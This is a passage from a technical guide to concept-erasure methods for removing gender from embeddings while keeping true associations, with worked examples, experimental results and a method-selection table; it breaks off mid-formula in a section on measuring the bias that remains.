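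Suppose 75% of the women in a hospital's data have a certain condition and 25% of the men do, so β = 0.5. A linear score for the condition would ideally average, say, 1.5 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't, whatever their gender. If you already knew whether someone had the condition, the score would tell you nothing more about their gender. But the average score is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 for women and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for men. These averages differ by 0.75, so the vectors the score is computed from do not linearly guard gender.

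In general, the group averages of such a score differ by β times the distance between its averages for people with and without the label. This is zero only if β is zero or the score is useless. When the label and the attribute are associated, no linear score can therefore meet all three of these conditions:

- its average differs between people with and without the label;
- among people with the same label, its average is the same in both groups;
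- its overall average is the same in both groups.

Linear guardedness enforces the third condition, so a score that still predicts the label has to violate the second. The simplest way to equalize the group averages is to lower every woman's score by 0.75 relative to the men's, but women then score lower than men with the same diagnosis. This may partly explain why the true-positive-rate gap in the biographies came back after refitting, since that gap compares women and men within one profession.

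He and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning the attribute. Imputation means guessing it from the label alone. In the example, anyone who knows who has the condition can guess gender with an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2 = 0.75, without seeing an embedding. Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about gender among people with the same diagnosis. Both contribute to the total covariance with gender:

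Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

In this formula, q is the share of people with the condition. Among people without it, c₀ is the covariance between the vectors and gender, ρ₀ is the share of women and μ₀ is the average vector; c₁, ρ₁ and μ₁ are the same quantities for people with it. The terms in c₀ and c₁ are linear conditional leakage, and the last term is the association due to the condition. LEACE makes the total zero. If the edited vectors still predict the condition linearly, the last term is not zero, so there must be some leakage to cancel it.

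Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which the same researchers propose, instead sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the last term unchanged. Fitting it requires both labels, but editing new vectors requires neither. It removes up to two directions, while LEACE removes one. The edited embeddings do not linearly guard gender overall, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association between gender and the condition. It therefore suits a statistical association on the keep list, but not one on the remove list.

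The size of β depends on what the system is supposed to predict. In the earlier example of nursing applicants, 80% of the women and 80% of the men were qualified. If the label is "qualified", β is zero and removing gender does not force any loss, even though 90% of the applicants are women. β could be large if the label were "works as a nurse". Anyone estimating the loss from an edit should use the label that matters for the decision.

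### Calculating the loss in advance

AUROC compares pairs of people, one with the condition and one without. He and colleagues use this to predict the loss, because the forced shift between women's and men's scores affects only pairs of mixed gender. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each of the four combinations of gender and condition. The separation Δ is the distance between the averages with and without the condition, in standard deviations. If it is the same for women and men, then:

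- for pairs of the same gender, AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2);
- for mixed pairs that follow the association, AUROC = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2);
- for mixed pairs that go against it, AUROC = Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2).

Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. In the hospital example, β is 0.5 and Δ is 1.5. A pair that follows the association consists of a woman with the condition and a man without it. With equal numbers of women and men, the formulas give:

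| Pair | Share of all pairs | AUROC without the shift | AUROC with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the condition, man without | 56.25% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Man with the condition, woman without | 6.25% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Two people of the same gender | 37.5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The gain in the second row does little to offset the loss in the first, because pairs that follow the association are nine times as common. With a weaker association of 0.1, the same calculation gives a drop in overall AUROC of only 0.003. The loss grows roughly with the square of the association, because a stronger association both increases the shift and makes the affected pairs more common.

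"Matriarch" is at the other extreme, where the useful label is almost the same as gender. In that case β is close to 1, and the AUROC for pairs that follow the association approaches Φ(0) = 0.5, which is chance level. An edit that prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender must also prevent them from detecting an association that is true by definition.

To estimate the loss for a real embedding:

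1. Using data that resemble the intended use, find the share of women and of men who have the label. Call these π_w and π_m.
2. Train a linear classifier for the label on the unedited vectors. On held-out data, measure its AUROC separately for pairs of women, pairs of men and the two kinds of mixed pair.
3. Convert the two same-gender AUROCs into separations with Δ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. An AUROC of 0.86 gives a separation of about 1.5.
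4. Calculate the shift δ = π_mΔ_m − π_wΔ_w. The predicted AUROC is Φ((Δ_w + δ)/√2) for a woman with the label and a man without it, and Φ((Δ_m − δ)/√2) for the reverse.
5. Subtract each prediction from the AUROC measured for that kind of mixed pair, multiply by the pair's share of all pairs, and add the two results.

The measured values in the last step matter because an unedited classifier may already use gender to rank mixed pairs, which would put its AUROC for them above the same-gender figure. For example, suppose 1% of the women in a dataset and 0.01% of the men have breast cancer. Then 99% of the cases are in women, but β is only 0.0099, so the forced shift is tiny. The edit could still make the classifier much worse, because it would remove the information that a male patient almost certainly does not have breast cancer.

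### A test on chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested their predictions on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The useful label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. The same mathematics applies to gender and any other attribute with two values. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. They edited vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, and tested them on patients whose images they had not used to fit the edit.

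| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier, only pairs without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Mixed pairs accounted for 0.128 of the LEACE loss, or 73%. The prediction for this part from the unedited vectors was 0.146, which was too high because the edit only partly equalised the averages on new patients. The forced shift also appeared where the theory predicts. Before the edit, AUROC was 0.063 higher for treated cases than for untreated ones, and after LEACE it was 0.194 lower.

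The first row of the table somewhat exaggerates the harm. The unedited classifier partly recognised the treatment tube instead of the collapsed lung, and doctors don't need a program to find patients who are already being treated. The second row excludes every image with a tube. On the remaining images, performance still fell by 0.078 with LEACE and by 0.032 with TC-LEACE, so LEACE did make collapsed lungs harder to detect, and the task-conditional version avoided more than half of that loss.

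The neural network lost only 0.021 with LEACE. Most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the vectors, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. The same was true of the chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still recover tube status with an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE, and TC-LEACE was no better at preventing this. LEACE reduces performance most, and protects most, when the model reading the vectors is linear. A team that uses a neural network may lose very little useful information, but it may not have hidden much either.

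Two common checks would have missed the leakage. A linear probe for the tube, tested on the data used to fit LEACE, necessarily scored exactly 0.5. An attacker without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors would appear to add nothing. TC-LEACE would also have looked worse than LEACE on the second check (0.857 against 0.804), because that check includes the association TC-LEACE is designed to keep in its measure of leakage.

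Another edit that researchers have proposed for medical images made the attribute it was meant to remove easier to recover among patients with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the part of each vector that a regression on the attribute predicts, which for two groups amounts to centring each group on its own average. Part of the difference between those averages comes from the diagnosis, and subtracting that part pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis but belong to different groups. A neural network's AUROC for recovering tube status within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical model, BiomedCLIP. Subtracting the average woman's vector from women's vectors and the average man's from men's could have the same effect wherever gender and the label are strongly associated.

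This result covers one pair of attributes from one hospital, and the researchers had explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. TC-LEACE estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images, so its guarantee held only approximately for new patients. Results were similar with two other image models, where LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by about 0.17 and TC-LEACE avoided roughly three quarters of that loss.

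### Weaker associations in photographs of faces

To see how the loss changes with the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They tested 85 pairs of attributes on vectors from four image models, treating one attribute in each pair as the useful label and removing the other. The associations ranged from 0 to 0.684, ignoring sign, but most were weak. Few pairs had gender as the attribute to remove, and none of those had an association much above 0.1.

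LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC on the useful label by very little. The part of the loss that came from mixed pairs averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the model, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where β averaged 0.226. For neural networks, it was never above about 0.003, even in that third. Predictions of this loss for linear classifiers, calculated from the unedited vectors, were off by only about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. This is the best evidence that the loss can be estimated before editing the vectors, but it applies only to linear classifiers. The calculation greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks and for TC-LEACE.

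LEACE caused only a small loss, but it also removed little of the attribute it targeted. Among photographs with the same useful label, attackers could still recover that attribute with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. By this measure, at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage remained.

TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the mixed-pair loss where associations were strongest. It did slightly worse than LEACE where associations were weakest, probably because it removes two directions and has almost no association to preserve. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They recommend TC-LEACE only for strong associations. They tested only binary attributes and labels, and they did not develop a nonlinear version.

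They suggest that removing race or sex from medical embeddings would also suppress real differences in disease rates. This follows from the theorem, but they have not measured the effect, so its size for gender is still unknown.

### The cost of hiding gender from nonlinear readers

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) studied what happens when an edit removes nonlinear information too. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if two variables are independent. First, a small neural network rewrites the vectors so that they depend less on gender but still depend on the original vectors and, if labels are available, on the person's profession. A second step picks out the features most closely related to the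 information to keep, while requiring them to have no measurable link to gender. Obliviator repeats these two steps many times.

Akbari and colleagues removed gender information gradually, so they could track accuracy on the useful task at each stage. To measure the gender information that remained, they trained ten nonlinear classifiers to guess gender and reported the accuracy of the best one. On *Bias in Bios*, gender accuracy fell from 99.4% to nearly 53.7%, the score for always guessing "man". In their comparisons on this dataset, the best earlier method stopped 8 to 14 points above that level.

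The loss in accuracy depended on the embedding model and on the labels. With BERT, accuracy at predicting profession fell noticeably as the last gender information was removed. It fell only slightly with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when profession labels were used to guide the edit. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, which may not exist in the real world.

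This is compatible with the theorem of He and colleagues, under which an informative score must leak something but the amount of accuracy lost is not fixed. Their formula for linear edits also suggests why better embeddings might lose less. With an association of 0.5 and a separation of 4, rather than the 1.5 in the earlier example, the AUROC for pairs that follow the association falls from 0.998 to 0.92, about half the earlier drop.

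Removing all gender information limits accuracy, however good the embedding model is. If the vectors contain no gender information, any classifier that uses only them must predict the condition equally often for women and men. In the hospital example, 75% of women and 25% of men have the condition. A classifier that predicts it for half of each group is wrong about at least 25% of the women and 25% of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, no other rate gives a lower average error, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

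Akbari and colleagues also varied the association directly, using tweets labelled "happy" or "sad" and changing the share of each class written in African-American English or Standard American English. They then removed race, inferred from dialect, until classifiers could guess it with only 55% accuracy.

| African-American English among "happy" / "sad" tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
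|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Removing race lowered the score by less than one point when there was no association, and by more than 14 when the association was strongest. The researchers attribute this to the skewed samples, which distort the estimate of how race and the vectors depend on each other. The association itself probably also contributed, since a tweet's sentiment is a strong clue to its dialect in the most skewed sample. In either case, fitting an edit to a dataset where women and men are unusually unequal will remove more information than the real population requires.

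Better methods can avoid some of the loss. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce a vector independent of gender and another to rebuild the original from that vector plus the person's gender. If the second network succeeds, the edited vector must still contain everything except gender. On *Bias in Bios* with BERT, this kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at the same level of removal, without using profession labels, so some of Obliviator's loss came from its method. Simai and colleagues also note that when the information to keep itself reveals the attribute, no method can keep all of that information and remove the attribute completely.

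## Choosing a removal method

No method can keep every true association and also hide gender completely, so each one needs a criterion for what to keep. Hard debiasing, for example, uses a list of gendered words, and SPLICE uses a label such as a person's profession. The choice therefore depends partly on what information you can supply. It also depends on whether you can retrain the system that uses the vectors, because retraining removes some of the differences between methods.

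### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed hard debiasing for static word embeddings. Once you have a gender direction v, with length 1 and pointing towards "she", there are three steps:

1. List the words that are gendered by definition. These keep their gender component.
2. Neutralise every other word by projecting out its component along v, then rescale the result to length 1.
3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words differ only in gender.

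The list of gendered words is the weak point, because any gendered word missing from it loses its gender. The researchers started from dictionary definitions, which gave them 218 gendered words out of 26,377. They then trained a linear classifier on these examples and ran it on the rest of the 3 million words and phrases, which expanded the list to 6,449. In cross-validation, the classifier had an F-score of only 0.63, where 1 means finding every gendered word and flagging no others. Some words, such as "nursing", have no right classification, because nursing is a profession open to anyone but the word also means breastfeeding.

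To equalise a pair, average the two vectors and remove the average's gender component, which leaves a vector ν. The new vectors are

w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v

with a plus sign for the feminine word and a minus sign for the masculine one. In an invented embedding whose coordinates stand for gender, family and law, "grandmother" might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), because English also uses "grandfather" as a verb for exempting something from a new rule. Then ν = (0, 0.72, 0.24), and the equalised vectors are (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) and (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24). If "babysit" is (0, 1, 0), its dot products with the two words were 0.8 and 0.64, and both are now 0.72. That removes the stereotype that grandmothers do the babysitting. But "grandmother" has also acquired half of the legal meaning of "grandfather", and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this loss.

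On the Google News embedding, crowd workers judged 19% of 150 generated analogies to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited one gave "physician". Appropriate analogies, such as the one between "prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer", remained. A soft version of the edit, which leaves some gender information in place to limit changes to the dot products between words, removed less of the bias.

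### Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)

Removing one direction leaves a lot of gender information behind. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed removing further directions until no linear classifier can find gender. Their method, INLP, works as follows:

1. Label a set of training vectors by gender.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weights form a vector u, which you scale to length 1.
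3. Replace every vector x with x − (x · u)u. All the vectors now lie in the classifier's nullspace, where its weights have no effect.
4. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

"Null It Out" tests iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction it uses. The test used GloVe embeddings of the 7,500 words furthest towards "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "he" and 7,500 with almost no gender component. Thirty-five rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two gendered groups apart from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand, with accuracy at 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he". After all 35 rounds,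 a small neural network could still tell the groups apart with 85% accuracy, because INLP guards only against linear classifiers.

INLP may also remove more than it needs to. Projecting out the difference between women's and men's average vectors, called "mean projection", is enough for linear guardedness. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that mean projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less. However, INLP scored better on one common test of stereotypes.

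INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the difference between the averages. Suppose women and men differ equally in two coordinates, one of which is much noisier. The classifier will rely mostly on the less noisy coordinate, so removing its direction leaves most of the difference in the noisy one, where the next classifier can use it. Each round also removes one dimension if the attribute has two values, so the 35 rounds that Agmon and colleagues ran on 128-dimensional clinical vectors would have removed more than a quarter of the space.

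INLP has an advantage when the aim is fair classification. To hide gender within each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. On *Bias in Bios* with BERT vectors, they ran 300 rounds and then retrained the profession classifier. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. LEACE reduced accuracy much less on the same dataset, but most of its improvement in the gap disappeared after retraining. The two experiments had different setups, so the comparison is rough.

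Like other methods, INLP removes more useful information when the attribute being removed is more strongly associated with what you want to predict. In a set of tweets where 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, removing race with INLP lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction from 84% to 67%.

INLP by itself does not protect true gender associations. When Dev and colleagues applied it to word embeddings in *OSCAR*, they exempted about 1,400 gendered words, which brings back the problem of incomplete lists. A nonlinear successor in *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and moves each vector separately, along the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest. Unlike INLP, it does not remove dimensions, but it also fails to protect true associations.

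### The gender-preserving autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which converts a vector into a new one, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original from it. Kaneko and Bollegala use the encoder's output as the edited embedding. They train the network on their four classes of words by minimising

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

- L_f is the error of a small network that tries to recognise feminine words from their edited vectors. It should output 1 for "waitress" and 0 for words in the other classes, so an output of 0.8 for "waitress" adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
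- L_m is the same error for masculine words.
- L_g adds up the squared dot products of neutral and stereotypical words with the gender direction. If the dot product for "nurse" is 0.3, it adds 0.09.
- L_r is the squared distance between each original vector and the decoder's reconstruction of it.

The λs are weights, which the researchers chose using 20 words from each class. They set the weight for reconstruction to 1 and the weight for each of the other terms to 0.0001. Raising the gender weights made the reconstructions worse.

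Since the network learns from examples, it could in principle treat an unlisted gendered word correctly. The researchers tested this with SemBias, in which each question offers four pairs of words: a definitional pair such as "waiter" and "waitress", a stereotypical pair such as "doctor" and "nurse", and two pairs unrelated to gender. The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference is closest in direction to "he" minus "she". The correct answer is the definitional pair. Of the 440 questions, 40 use two definitional pairs absent from the training examples.

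| Embedding | Definitional / stereotypical answers, all questions | Definitional / stereotypical answers, 40 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GloVe | 80.2% / 10.9% | 57.5% / 20% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% / 9.5% | 25% / 47.5% |
| Autoencoder without the gender terms | 82.7% / 8.2% | 62.5% / 17.5% |
| Gender-preserving autoencoder | 84.3% / 8.0% | 65% / 15% |

Hard debiasing did well overall, but on the held-out questions it found the definitional pair only 25% of the time, the same as guessing. It probably neutralised those pairs because its classifier did not label them as gendered. The gender-preserving autoencoder did much better, but so did an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. The two autoencoders differ by one answer in each column on the held-out questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from simply passing the vectors through an autoencoder, which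 is unsurprising given the small weights on the gender terms.

In plots of individual words, stereotypical words lose much of their gender component while gendered words keep most of theirs, as intended. But the method doesn't guarantee this for any particular word, and it doesn't protect against a classifier trained to recover gender. Training the plain autoencoder too would show how much the gender terms contribute.

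### OSCaR

Dev and colleagues designed OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) more narrowly, to make gender independent of one other concept, such as occupation. It leaves the rest of the embedding alone and needs no list of words to protect. They found the gender direction from "he" and "she", and the occupation direction from ten words including "scientist", "nurse" and "banker".

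These two directions define a plane. OSCaR changes only the part of each vector that lies in this plane, so in a 300-dimensional embedding the other 298 coordinates stay the same. Let α be the angle between the two directions. Rotating the occupation direction by θ = 90° − α puts it at right angles to gender. Other words get part of this rotation. If a word's position in the plane is at angle φ from the gender direction, on the same side as the occupation direction, it rotates by

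- θφ/α if φ is at most α;
- θ(180° − φ)/(180° − α) if φ is larger.

A word on the other side rotates by the same amount as the point directly opposite it. If α is 60°, so that θ is 30°, the rule gives these results for words whose part in the plane has length 1:

| Angle from gender before | Rotation | Angle after | Gender component before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (gender direction) | 0° | 0° | 1 / 1 |
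| 30° | 15° | 45° | 0.87 / 0.71 |
| 60° (occupation direction) | 30° | 90° | 0.5 / 0 |
| 90° | 22.5° | 112.5° | 0 / −0.38 |
| 120° | 15° | 135° | −0.5 / −0.71 |

OSCaR makes the two directions independent but doesn't make each occupation neutral. Words near the gender direction, possibly including "matriarch", keep most of their gender. But in the bottom rows, a word that had no gender component in this plane acquires one, and a word that leaned towards the opposite gender leans further. This side effect is smaller if the two directions were almost at right angles to begin with, or if little of the word's vector lies in the plane.

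In their method section, Dev and colleagues describe OSCaR as keeping the gender direction fixed and rotating the occupation direction, but in their experiments they fixed the occupation direction and rotated the gender direction. Anyone reproducing their results should do the same as in the experiments, since the choice determines which words move most.

With GloVe, OSCaR kept more true gender information than linear projection and reduced bias by a similar amount in the researchers' NLI tests. The rotation is also differentiable almost everywhere, so it can stay in a model during further training. However, OSCaR separates gender only from the concept you name. As Holstege and colleagues point out, it also does not provide linear guardedness, so it is the wrong choice if a classifier must not be able to detect gender.

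### DeSIP

In *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021) let the user specify the routes by which gender is allowed to influence embeddings. They note that gendered words also carry other meanings. "Bride" and "bridegroom", for example, are both about weddings, so removing everything that resembles either word would also remove information about weddings. Their method, DeSIP, therefore uses differences such as "bridegroom" minus "bride", in which much of the shared meaning cancels out.

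One version of DeSIP first removes from each word's vector everything that lies along these differences. It then uses a regression to estimate the part of the original vector that came through "resolving" words, through which the user accepts gender's influence, and adds that part back. This could work for statistical associations on a keep list. But Ding and colleagues chose as resolving words the adjectives and nouns most similar to the gender differences. Similarity to gender does not make a word's influence acceptable, so a user would still have to choose the words by hand. Another version blocks gender's influence through words where the user considers it unacceptable.

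### SPLICE

The methods so far choose what to keep by looking at words. SPLICE, from Holstege and colleagues, uses a label for the task, so it also works for vectors that represent whole documents. (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) cites it as SPLINCE.) Each person in the data needs a gender z and a useful label y, such as whether they are a professor. For vectors centred on zero, the edit multiplies each vector x by a matrix P that satisfies

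P Cov(x, z) = 0

P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The condition on z is linear guardedness, which LEACE also achieves. The condition on y keeps the difference between the average vector for professors and the average vector for non-professors unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLICE makes the smallest average squared change. Like LEACE, it projects whitened vectors.

Suppose the vectors are already whitened, women and men differ on average only in the first coordinate, and professors differ from other people along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns the vector (1, 0.5) into (0, 0.5) and shortens the professor direction to (0, 0.8). SPLICE instead replaces the first coordinate with 0.75 times the second, which has the same average for women and men. This turns (1, 0.5) into (0.375, 0.5) and leaves the professor direction unchanged, because 0.75 × 0.8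 = 0.6.

SPLICE has a problem when the label's direction is almost the same as the gender direction. If professors differed from others along (0.99, 0.14), SPLICE would have to fill the first coordinate with about seven times the second, which would multiply any noise in the second by about seven. If the two directions coincide, as they would for a label such as "the text describes a matriarch", no edit can satisfy both conditions.

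SPLICE also does not avoid the conflict that He and colleagues proved. When profession and gender are associated, women and men in the same profession still have different average vectors.

### When retraining makes the edits equivalent

In the example, the first coordinate after SPLICE is only a scaled copy of the second, so SPLICE recovered nothing from the original first coordinate. The edited vectors therefore contain the same information after SPLICE as after LEACE, which is why the equal-predictions theorem of Holstege and colleagues applies to them.

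The proof covers any two projections, A and B, that remove the same directions. If A gives two people the same edited vector, their original vectors differed only in the removed directions, so B also gives them the same vector. An invertible linear map therefore converts A's output into B's. Using this map, you can turn any linear classifier on A's output into one that gives the same scores on B's output, and vice versa, so the lowest possible training loss is the same after either edit. If the loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights, the two trained classifiers make identical predictions.

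Suppose the best score in the example is simply the second coordinate. A classifier can calculate it with weights (0, 1) after LEACE, or with weights (0.48, 0.64) after SPLICE, since 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.64 = 1. The predictions are the same. But the theorem leaves two cases in which SPLICE can make a difference:

- **The classifier has a penalty on large weights.** The squared weights add up to 1 after LEACE but only 0.64 after SPLICE. The same score costs less, so a penalised classifier can make more use of it.
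- **The classifier is frozen.** If its weights stay at (0.6, 0.8), the gap between the average scores of professors and others falls to 64% of its original size after LEACE. After SPLICE it does not change.

A frozen model is the usual situation with language models, since retraining them is expensive.

Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on *Bias in Bios*. They trained BERT to recognise professors, edited its final vectors, and refitted a classifier with a penalty on large weights. They varied the association between gender and being a professor by choosing which biographies to include. In the weakest version, half of the men and half of the women were professors. In the strongest, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were. The test biographies had no such association, so a classifier could not do well by guessing from gender.

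As the association grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and mean projection, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-classified combination of gender and profession. At the strongest association, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the professor label, mean projection kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. With a very small penalty, the difference between the methods disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

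SPLICE's advantage also disappeared on the full dataset of 28 professions, where associations with gender are weaker. With the original classifier left in place, accuracy was 81.1% after either SPLICE or LEACE and 78.4% after mean projection. After the classifier was retrained, all three scored about 81.5%, even with a penalty. SPLICE therefore seems worth the extra effort mainly when the association is strong. Holding the covariance fixed can also distort the vectors. In a language model, trying to preserve 40 professions at once gave worse results as more layers were edited. The paper offers no theory yet of when SPLICE should beat LEACE.

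### Dual debiasing

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, edited a language model's weights instead of its vectors. They wanted the model to make "he" and "she" about equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because", but to prefer "he" after "The king laughed because". The method has five steps:

1. Fill 11 sentence templates with 219 stereotyped professions, then with 13 factual pairs such as "king" and "queen".
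2. Run the sentences through the model and record the vectors that enter a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Also calculate which output vectors would make a gendered word most likely.
3. Split the layer's output into dimensions at right angles to each other, and measure how strongly each varies with stereotypes and with factual gender.
4. Use LEACE to erase the dimensions linked to stereotypes, but spare any whose link to stereotypes is less than t times its link to factual gender.
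5. Multiply the layer's weights by the resulting projection, and do the same for other layers.

The paper proves that LEACE leaves factual gender untouched if factual gender and stereotypes occupy orthogonal dimensions and are independent given the vector. It considers these assumptions too strong for real models, so it introduces the threshold t. A higher t protects more factual gender but also leaves more stereotyping.

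With t set to 0.05, the researchers edited 12 layers of Llama 2 13B. In the first layer, the method erased 712 dimensions and kept 12. Across the layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and kept between 31% and 46% of the covariance with factual gender. They also measured how much the model's probability of "he" minus that of "she" changed when a word's stereotype score or factual score rose by one point.

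| Model | Unedited: stereotype / factual | Edited with LEACE alone | Dual debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

Dual debiasing kept more factual gender than LEACE alone in every model, but it also left more stereotyping. This tradeoff looks good in Llama 2 13B but not in Llama 3 8B, where factual gender had 1.5 times the effect of stereotypes after dual debiasing, compared with 1.9 times after LEACE alone. In Llama 3 8B, protecting factual gender seems mostly to have weakened the removal of stereotypes. Accuracy on science questions fell by up to 3.6 points, with the largest drop also in Llama 3 8B.

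The case for protection is stronger in translation, since German and Czech mark the gender of most professions. In a translation model tested on Czech, LEACE alone widened the accuracy gap between masculine and feminine professions from 2.1 to 17.7 points, while dual debiasing with t at 1 kept it to 7.2. In German, LEACE alone widened the gap from 3.7 to 10.0. Dual debiasing reduced it to 3.3 with t at 0.05, but reversed it to −10.1 with t at 1. The threshold therefore needs tuning for each language.

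### Matching the method to the situation

The last column gives the main thing to check after using each method.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Word embedding, nearly complete list of gendered words | Hard debiasing | Unlisted gendered words lose their gender |
| Word embedding, incomplete lists but good examples of all four classes | Gender-preserving autoencoder | The gender terms may contribute little |
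| Word embedding, no protected list, one harmful association | OSCaR | Gender stays detectable, and some words may gain a lean |
| Task unknown, or a linear classifier that you will retrain without a penalty | LEACE or mean projection | Neither protects chosen information, and SPLICE would not help after retraining |
| Known task, strong association with gender, classifier frozen or penalised | SPLICE | Large distortions if the label and gender nearly coincide |
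| Known task, strong and accurate association that you want to keep | TC-LEACE | Gender is not linearly guarded overall |
| Known task, equal treatment within each profession matters more than accuracy | INLP, trained within professions | It may remove too many dimensions |
| A neural network will read the vectors | A nonlinear method such as Obliviator | Useful information may be lost with the last traces of gender |
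| Language model whose weights you can edit | Dual debiasing | Protecting facts may also protect stereotypes |

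## Measuring the bias that remains

An edited embedding can pass one test of remaining bias and fail another, because the tests measure gender in different places. The quickest tests compare vectors inside the embedding. With more work, a tester can then build a model on the embedding and test it on sentences, and finally check the decisions of the system that people will use. Only this last check shows whether women and men get different results.

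### Direct bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far supposedly neutral words lean along the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/n) Σ |cos(w, v)|ᶜ

Here n is the number of neutral words w, v is the gender direction and c sets how strict the test is. Suppose three words have cosines of 0.3, −0.1 and 0 with the gender direction. With c = 1, direct bias is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. The absolute values stop female and male leans from cancelling out. With c = 0, any nonzero cosine counts as 1, so the score is 2/3. This stricter setting suits uses such as choosing between candidates, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. Direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the unedited Google News embedding.

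Projection always reduces this score to zero if the test uses the same gender direction as the edit, so a zero confirms little more than that the code ran correctly. A direction built from other words gives a better test. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, built one direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and another from common first names, and the cosine between them was 0.81. If you project out the word-pair direction, a vector along the names direction keeps √(1 − 0.81²), or 59%, of its length.

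Direct bias also misses links between neutral words, such as "receptionist" and "softball". For these, Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated the share of a similarity that disappears when gender does:

β(w, u) = (w · u − cos(w′, u′)) / (w · u)

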